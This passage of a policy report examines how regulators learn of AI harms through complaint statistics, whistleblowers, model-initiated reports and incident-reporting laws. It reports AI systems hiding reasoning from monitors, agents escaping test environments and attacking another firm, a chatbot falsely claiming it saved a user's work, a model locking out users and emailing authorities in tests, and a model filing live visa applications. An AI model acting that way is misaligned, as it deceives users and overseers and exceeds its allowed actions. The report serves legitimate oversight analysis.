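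But the ratio does not show that the chatbot's users are four times as likely to develop delusions, because the agency doesn't know how many users there are. The calculation uses complaints as a stand-in, so complaints about unrelated problems can distort it. Suppose the company makes its subscription harder to cancel, and users file another 2,000 complaints about billing. Delusions now appear in 40 of 4,000 complaints, or 1%, and the ratio falls to 2, although just as many people have been harmed.

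Press coverage can instead inflate the ratio. In August 2025, several outlets, including The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), reported on "AI psychosis", a label for cases in which people lose touch with reality after heavy chatbot use. Suppose that delusions are equally common with every chatbot, and that they are reported in 10 of an agency's 2,000 complaints about one chatbot and 60 of its 12,000 complaints about the rest. The ratio is 1. Newspapers then run stories that name only the first chatbot, and 30 of its users complain about delusions they had months ago. The count for that chatbot rises to 40 out of 2,030, and the ratio to 3.9. Even if all 30 complaints are true, the signal is false, because users of the other chatbots had the same experiences but saw no story that prompted them to complain.

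Analysts can check whether news coverage prompted complaints by looking at dates. Five of the eight complaints that Gizmodo reproduced are from February to April 2025. They came before the Inquirer's article and a widely read New York Times story that June, which Florida's lawyers cite, so neither story can have prompted them. Analysts can also recalculate the ratio using only complaints from before the coverage, or check whether complaints about old events suddenly increased.

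Even a real signal doesn't show what caused the harm. A psychotherapist told the Inquirer that AI probably doesn't create new mental illness but can push someone who is already vulnerable over the edge. If one chatbot attracts more users who are vulnerable, it could have a high ratio without being more dangerous than its competitors. Regulators can best use the ratio to decide which complaints to read first.

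### Testing whether a system harms one group more than others

The proportional reporting ratio compares products. A regulator may also want to know whether a single product, such as a lender's algorithm, harms some groups of people more than others. Checking complaints as they arrive could reveal this sooner than waiting for a year of data, but an analyst who checks every day will eventually see a striking pattern by chance. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that accounts for repeated checking.

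The agency first lists the groups it cares about, which can overlap, and finds each group's share of everyone who used the system. It then chooses β, the factor by which a group must be overrepresented among the reports to count as a concern. If women under 25 are 10% of loan applicants and β is 1.5, the test checks for evidence that they file more than 15% of the reports. The agency also chooses α, the risk it will accept of ever wrongly flagging any group.

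In the version that performed best overall, the calculation works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. After every report, the software updates the gambler's money:

new amount = old amount × (1 + λ(x − β × group's share of users))

Here x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. With λ at 1, a report from a woman under 25 multiplies the money by 1.85 and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group files exactly 15% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. If the group files 30%, the money tends to grow. The real test adjusts λ after each report to make the money grow as fast as possible.

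The software flags a group when its gambler's money reaches the number of groups divided by α. With 29 groups and an α of 0.1, that is $290. A gambler who can't expect a profit has at most a 1 in 290 chance of reaching $290, however long the betting continues. Across 29 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is therefore at most 29/290, or 10%. In the invented loan example, the gambler for a group that files 30% of the reports would typically reach $290 after about 80 reports.

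The test shows only that a group files more than its share of reports, which could mean that its members complain more readily. To draw a conclusion about harm, Dai and colleagues assume that a group's number of reports per harm is at most b times the average. A group's overrepresentation among reports equals its risk of harm multiplied by its number of reports per harm, both relative to the average, so a group flagged at β must have at least β/b times the average risk. For instance, if no group files over 25% more reports per harm than average (b = 1.25) and the test flags a group at β = 1.75, that group's risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

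The method also requires the agency to know who uses the system. A mortgage regulator has such data, but the FTC would have to get it from a chatbot's developer. The basic test also assumes that reports arrive independently, which a newspaper story or an organized campaign would violate. Dai and colleagues say that this assumption can be relaxed.

Dai and colleagues tried the test on two sets of real data. The first was reports to the US vaccine safety database of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most at risk. However, Dai and colleagues knew in advance to look for myocarditis. A regulator watching a new AI system would first have to work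 out which harm to test for.

The second set was 2019 mortgage data from three large lenders, covering 183,000 applicants and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. No complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated them, varying which rejected applicants complained. They looked for groups whose members were often refused a loan despite healthy finances. The table gives the betting version's average results over 100 runs. "True risk" is the rate of such refusals in the first group flagged, relative to the average.

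| Who complains | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True risk | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test correctly identified groups that were worse off even when most complaints came from people whom a lender had good reason to refuse. Making the test stricter by raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. A quicker version of the test was less reliable. In one setting, the first groups it flagged had an average risk of only 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else.

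Raval's findings suggest a more serious weakness in the test, which guards against overreporting but can miss harm to groups that underreport. A group that files half as many reports per harm as average would have to suffer 2.4 times the average harm before it became overrepresented by a factor of 1.2. An agency could adjust for this if it knew how willing each group is to complain, but Raval needed the customer records of nine companies to estimate that for fraud.

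### Harms that nobody can complain about

The Dai test is useful because the people who complain don't have to know that anyone discriminated against them. A rejected mortgage applicant only has to report the rejection, and the software does the comparing. But the applicant does need to know that something bad happened.

People often can't complain about an algorithm's harms because they don't know it affected them. Applicants whom a hiring algorithm screens out usually hear only that the employer chose another candidate, which may help explain why New York City has received so few complaints under its law on such algorithms. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but residents didn't learn about it until October 2018, so for 20 months they couldn't have complained that it was sending police to the wrong streets.

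Chatbots can leave even less evidence of harm. A paying ChatGPT user in Pennsylvania with a chronic illness wrote to the FTC after spending hours writing with the chatbot and asking it to save the work. It falsely replied that it had done so and that human support staff were on their way to help. The user found out because the files were mostly blank, fragmentary or rewritten. If the chatbot had produced a complete document with a few wrong facts about the illness, the user might not have noticed anything to report.

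## Whistleblowers

An employee who has read a chatbot's test results may know how often it makes mistakes that its users never notice. The employee can become a whistleblower and tell a regulator.

### What only insiders know

Insiders are often the only people who can report problems with unreleased models, because customers have not used them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a "cover story". OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold models back even when that is costly.

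Insiders can also tell a regulator what a company knew and when. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its models had escaped a test environment before the Hugging Face break-in. Ignoring a warning is much worse than missing one, but outsiders can't tell which happened without internal messages or a witness.

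A disclosure is more useful to an agency when it identifies specific documents. If an employee gives the title and date of an internal evaluation, the agency can demand that document and read it. An agency that has only a news story with anonymous sources can't question them and would have to guess which test results to request.

### OpenAI's nondisclosure terms

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of his vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns.

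In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward for doing so. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already dropped its non-disparagement terms.

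This complaint was unusually easy for a regulator to understand because SEC staff could compare the wording of a contract with the wording of a rule without knowing anything about AI. But the SEC is not known to have brought a case over the terms, and it has since put less emphasis on enforcing the rule, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The complaint exposed an obstacle that might have been preventing other reports, but it contained no information about any model.

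### Meta's chatbot standards

Officials learned of the Meta document that permitted "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children from a Reuters story published on August 14, 2025. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. On August 15, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation, and by the end of the month 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety. In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions.

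The FTC did not say that the leak had prompted its orders, and Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI between the leak and the orders. The leak exposed the policy behind the chats but not how many children had had them, so officials still had to ask Meta for that number.

Whoever leaked the document took a legal risk, because American law gives company employees little protection if they go to a journalist instead of an agency.

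### OpenAI's loss of control in testing

Several insiders spoke publicly in 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council in October that companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals nobody gave them, according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). The disclosures most directly relevant to regulators' work concerned OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser.

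California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator examining the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's phrase "breach of trust". The researchers deny it and say their outside contacts were part of their jobs. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations. Koch is an advocate who runs a group that supports whistleblowers, but his account gives both sides' explanations.

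California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. By then the company had admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of the rest and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

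The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Their informed opinion may have helped persuade the state to act, but the opening of the complaint attributes the figure of 80 to OpenAI, not to a whistleblower. The state still lacked a description of the 50 or more undisclosed incidents. Some employees could presumably have supplied one, but it is uncertain whether they will. The fired researchers say their dismissal will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, a claim OpenAI answered in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect the company's whistleblowers.

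### Who can report under California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it also protects some whistleblowers. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

SB 53 gives the strongest rights to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

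Covered employees may report that the company has violated SB 53. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. Other employees are protected only by California's older, general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations. That law would protect a marketing employee who reports that the company's published safety claims are false, but not one who reports a lawful danger.

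The text of the law on FindLaw defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
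- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Some invented cases show where the line falls.

| What the employee has found | Reportable as a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot is likely to persuade 300 users, one at a time, to stop taking vital medicine | Probably not, because the deaths would not come from a single incident |
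| Criminals could direct the model to carry out a $2 billion cyberattack | Probably not, because people would be directing it |
| In a test, an agent broke out and entered another firm's network, doing little damage | Possibly, if it shows that a far larger attack is a material risk |

The employee in the first case could still report the company for breaking another law, such as one against deceiving consumers. The third case matters most for subtle misbehavior. Under the law, a small event can count if it reveals a large enough risk of great harm, even if that harm has not occurred. Companies must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has failed to report such deception may report that failure.

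An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The Labor Code section published on FindLaw also lets a court block the retaliation while the case continues and award attorney's fees. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

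SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators. An earlier draft protected them, but legislators removed that protection at the last minute, according to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. Outside evaluators test models for developers, sometimes before anyone else outside the company has seen them. Without the protection, a developer can use a nondisclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a danger, even an urgent one.

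### The argument over SB 53

The threshold in California's law has drawn the sharpest criticism. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the law's definitions unprecedented and notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a finance law, sets no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation. LawAI adds that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Luskin expects companies to contest every qualification in court and thinks some employees would do better with an ordinary wrongful dismissal claim.

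Luskin goes further and argues that whistleblowers would need more than a good-faith belief, making the law "all but unusable". LawAI disagrees, saying that the "reasonable cause to believe" standard generally favors whistleblowers. LawAI seems to be right about the text, because an employee doesn't have to prove that the danger exists. But the employee has to guess whether the harm would pass 50 victims or $1 billion, and frontier risks are very hard to estimate. Someone who is unsure may say nothing.

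The penalty for retaliation is less disputed. It is at most $10,000 per violation. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, so the maximum penalty is slightly less than one week's pay. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

In its defense, SB 53 added protections without removing any. Before it passed, California employees had no protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. LawAI says the law significantly increases the number of safety issues that people can report. Ganz and Koch call the new rights unprecedented, but object that the law leaves employees, rather than companies, to warn of specific dangers before harm occurs. They also hope the law will force the state to develop expertise, and say the attorney general's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

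Before SB 53 passed, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy said that extending whistleblower protections to contractors and other third parties might improve accountability but would cost companies more, because they might need extra reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* replies that European law already requires such channels and that most of the same companies comply. That answers the concern about cost well, but a harder problem is that evaluators often depend on developers for access. Unless the law also required access, a company might give less of it to an evaluator that could go to the government.

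It is too early to judge the law by its results, because the attorney general's first annual report to the governor and legislature on disclosures by covered employees is not due until January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), New York's attorney general did not wait for a special AI whistleblower law and in September 2026 invited AI workers to report such practices through an existing portal that accepts anonymous complaints.

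### Europe's reporting tool and the federal bill

The European Commission opened the AI Office's whistleblower tool on November 24, 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through an encrypted inbox. But the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which forbids retaliation, has covered violations of the AI Act only since August 2, 2026. For the tool's first eight months, a person could report a violation of the Act and have no protection unless the conduct also broke another EU law that the directive covered.

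The directive is much broader than SB 53. The AI Whistleblower Initiative explains that it covers almost anyone who deals with a company professionally, including suppliers, shareholders, unpaid advisers and evaluators. It also protects people who go public after other channels have failed, and the company has to prove that it did not retaliate. The directive covers reports about breaches of law, not about dangers that break no law. This may matter little for frontier models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger could itself be a breach. The larger problem is that an engineer in San Francisco can use the tool but may get little help from a European law if an American employer fires them.

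In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. His office blamed restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging reports, which was also the main allegation in the complaint to the SEC. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups endorsed the bill. But in June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no action on it since its introduction, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the current proposals.

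| | California SB 53 | EU tool and directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Covered employees; other employees for violations of law only | Almost anyone with a professional connection | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of SB 53, or catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to serious dangers |
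| Threshold of harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion, for risks | None | No number of victims or sum of money |
| Outside the company, they may go to | Attorney general or a federal authority | AI Office | Federal agencies or Congress |
| Outside evaluators | Excluded | Included | Possibly, as contractors |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Tool open since November 2025, protection since August 2026 | In committee |

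The federal bill would also reinstate fired employees with double back pay and void agreements that force disputes into private arbitration. SB 53 permits such agreements.

### Whether employees expect to be understood

Legal protection does little if employees think a report would be pointless. The AI Whistleblower Initiative surveyed people at frontier AI companies and asked how confident they were that the government would understand and act on a concern. Ganz and Koch report that every respondent was either "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All".

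The survey results do not include the sample size. If ten people answered, the true share of employees who lack confidence could be as low as 69% (the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval). If a hundred answered, it could hardly be below 96%. Both figures assume a random sample, which this was not. The initiative invited current and former employees to answer an anonymous questionnaire, and people worried about whistleblowing were probably more likely to accept. The survey is good evidence that some insiders distrust the government's competence, but not that they all do.

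One American employee said they would not try to contact a regulator because they did not know which person or agency to approach. Another did not know their own company's procedure and felt uncomfortable asking.

The employees' distrust means that the last two steps of the four-step product are not independent. If an agency is bad at understanding reports, insiders who expect this will send fewer of them. Hiring one official who can follow a technical disclosure might therefore improve the agency's understanding of reports and, if employees hear about it, also increase the number it receives. Ganz and Koch's guide recommends that agencies have technical expertise, acknowledge reports by a deadline and publish what happened to past ones.

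### What fraud cases show about employees

AI whistleblowing is too new to have good statistics, but economists have studied how corporate fraud comes to light. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

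Advocates often use a higher figure. In their guide, Ganz and Koch cite a law review article for the claim that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud in other industries and internal audits 16.5%. The 40% figure probably doesn't count the same things as Dyck and colleagues' lower one. Dyck and colleagues looked only at large listed companies and at frauds that became public, so they would have missed a theft that an employee reported to a manager. Their figure is the better comparison for a frontier lab whose management already knows about the problem.

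In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result of speaking up. These are the employees' own accounts, but they fit the pattern of disputes at AI companies.

Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the study but only 14% of the others. Health care may differ in other ways, such as how easily a nurse or clerk can recognize a false bill, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

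In the earlier example of 20 engineers, the chance that at least one goes to a regulator was about 18%. If a reward raised each engineer's chance from 1% to 3%, that chance would rise to about 46%. The 3% is invented, but it is roughly in proportion to the health care gap.

Few whistleblower rewards exist for AI safety. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million, but only for securities violations, such as lying to investors about a model's safety. Debevoise reports that the SEC awarded only $60 million in fiscal 2025, far less than in earlier years. SB 53 offers no reward. A 30% share of its maximum $1 million fine would be $300,000, which is similar to the roughly $245,000 to $317,000 that an Anthropic engineer on median pay receives each year in equity alone.

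These percentages cover only frauds that were caught. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. The estimate comes from comparing how much fraud then emerged at these companies and at others. Where fraud stayed hidden, employees had either kept quiet or not known about it.

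### Who speaks, and about what

Some whistleblowers have a grievance. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming that it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, including its safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He now heads an AI safety think tank, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes. He has reasons to emphasize the worst of what he saw, and xAI has reasons to deny it. OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. A regulator usually can't tell from outside who is right about a firing, but it often doesn't need to, because a source's grievance doesn't change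 whether an internal test report is true. The agency can also ask the company for any documents the source left out.

Equity makes up about half of pay in the Anthropic figures, so a person who might lose unvested shares by speaking out has much more at stake than one who has already sold their shares. Ganz and Koch's guide adds that foreign employees risk losing their visas along with their jobs. Regulators are therefore likely to hear disproportionately from people who are rich, are citizens or have already left the company. Those who have left may describe models that the company has since replaced.

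Most of the whistleblowers in the AI cases come from safety teams, which see dangerous-capability tests and failed safeguards but may know little about how a company obtains data or keeps users engaged. SB 53 reinforces this imbalance by giving its broadest rights to people who manage the risk of critical incidents. Because safety researchers are employed to find and describe dangers, an employer can argue that they were doing their job when they reported a danger, not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch want the law to rule out that argument.

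Finally, employees can't report what they haven't noticed. OpenAI told California that it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face informed it. If that is true, even an employee with full legal protection and direct access to the attorney general could not have reported the attack while it was happening. Employees may also have nothing to report if a model has learned to hide its reasoning from the people who monitor it.

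### Reports from AI models

An AI model may find things that employees miss, since it can read every file it has access to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes tests in which the model sometimes reported wrongdoing on its own. The testers gave it command-line access, evidence of serious misconduct by its users and an instruction to act boldly. In some runs, it locked users out of their systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one run, it wrote to the Food and Drug Administration about a drug company that was falsifying clinical trial data.

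The email accused a fictional company of a crime that had not happened. Anyone who can give a model forged documents might get it to falsely accuse a real one. Anthropic warned that such reports could misfire when a model has incomplete or misleading information.

Whether a model reports also depends on how people set it up. Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged misconduct in front of several models. Reporting rates varied widely between model families, rose when the instructions told the model to act morally, and fell when the assigned task was more complex. If an agency received more tips from one company's model than from another's, it could not conclude that the first company's users were behaving worse. A hundred similar tips from copies of one model might also reflect a single mistake, whereas a hundred employees would at least have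 judged the matter separately.

At most, an agency could look for the documents such a tip mentions. A model that was deceiving its developer would also have no reason to send a tip about itself.

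## Incident reports required by law

Customers and employees who know about a harm can choose whether to report it, but incident-reporting laws try to remove that choice for companies. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that a law or guideline defines. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Each law requires companies to notify an authority only when the harm or danger exceeds a set level, called the *reporting threshold*.

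### Five reporting duties

Three American states have passed incident-reporting laws for frontier models, and the EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The other covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most powerful ones.

The state entries below follow California's reporting section, as published by Counsel Stack; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the EU deadlines for high-risk systems, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the duty for general-purpose models. *Internal use* means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without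 public release.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2026 in the original Act; Commission later proposed a delay | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of the systems | Providers of the models |
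| What counts | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Without undue delay |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |
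| Near misses | Only some deception by a model | Same | Same | No | No, on the definition's wording |
| Internal use | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Same | Same | Only if the system is also on the market | Unclear |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal did not delay the duty for general-purpose models, the duty that matters most for frontier developers.

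In the United States, only California's reporting duty is in force so far. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6.

New York and Illinois can both fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York's penalty clause applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

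### What counts as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. It is any of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this "results in death or bodily injury"
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
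- a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and outside a test designed to elicit such behavior

The first three require someone to have been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, these laws would not require the developer to report it until the theft led to an injury. A state would learn of 50 deaths without a company's report, although it might not learn that a model had contributed to them.

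Only the fourth item covers subtle misbehavior. It exempts tests designed to provoke deception, which makes sense because developers should not have to report every time such a test succeeds. But the exception is narrow, so if a model deceives its developer during an ordinary test of its coding ability, that could still count as an incident.

The EU definition covers a wider range of harm than California's but a narrower range of model behavior. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a serious incident directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, so if a chatbot persuaded a user to stop taking vital medicine and the user died, that could be a serious incident in the EU, but probably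 not a critical safety incident in California. A model that deceived its developer without hurting anyone would not meet the EU definition.

Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's published guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. This definition would cover more of what AI agents have done in 2026, but the guidance is not binding.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act. The comparison found that neither had a mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the threshold, or for escalating an incident because its harm would be irreversible.

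### When the deadline starts

The 15-day and 72-hour reporting deadlines start counting at different moments. In a hypothetical case, an agent deceives its developer's monitoring system on March 1, and a reviewer notices odd logs on March 20. By March 23, the team has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. An internal investigation confirms it on April 30.

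In New York and Illinois, the report is due by March 26. In California, the company has 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so if it did so on March 23, the report is due by April 7. If a court accepted that the company discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, the deadline would be May 15, 50 days later than in the other two states. A company that investigates slowly might therefore gain time in California, but not under a reasonable-belief standard.

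A reporting deadline does not shorten the first 19 days, when the company had not noticed anything. That period can be much longer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October.

All three states require faster reporting when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Early reports will often be incomplete, so the states let developers file amended ones. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft template, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and a definite cause can wait for the final report.

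### The federal position

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad federal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws cover some of the consequences. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. But a developer that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there is no data breach, effect on investors or injured consumer.

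In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models, which was supposed to fill in a practice form, had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. According to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials.

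The next day, the federal government's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published a more detailed document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI and lists ten practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, including collecting evidence, shutting down undesired activity and notifying the government.

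The agencies define a control incident as an event involving "significant uninstructed actions" by one or more agents that breach the operator's limits on the task or the safeguards for human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys instructions that a hacker hid in a web page, the hacker is the primary cause and the event is not a control incident. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

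This definition covers events that affect nobody outside the company, whether they happen during development, evaluation or use. It comes far closer than the state laws to covering what a regulator would want to know about subtle misbehavior. The main uncertainty is what "significant" means. The agencies leave a common system of severity scores for future work.

The ten practices are voluntary, and a task force announcement cannot create a legal duty. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found that no federal law clearly required companies to report when an agent breaks out of its controls. Companies may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the administration. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia had already signed a White House accord promising four layers of controls and audits.

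States could give federal guidance more force. California and New York let their agencies designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose the federal document would violate state law by not following it. It is doubtful whether the October practices are specific enough to qualify. California also might not receive reports from developers that chose the substitute, because its law does not require reports under the substitute to go to the state, whereas New York's law requires developers to send the state copies.

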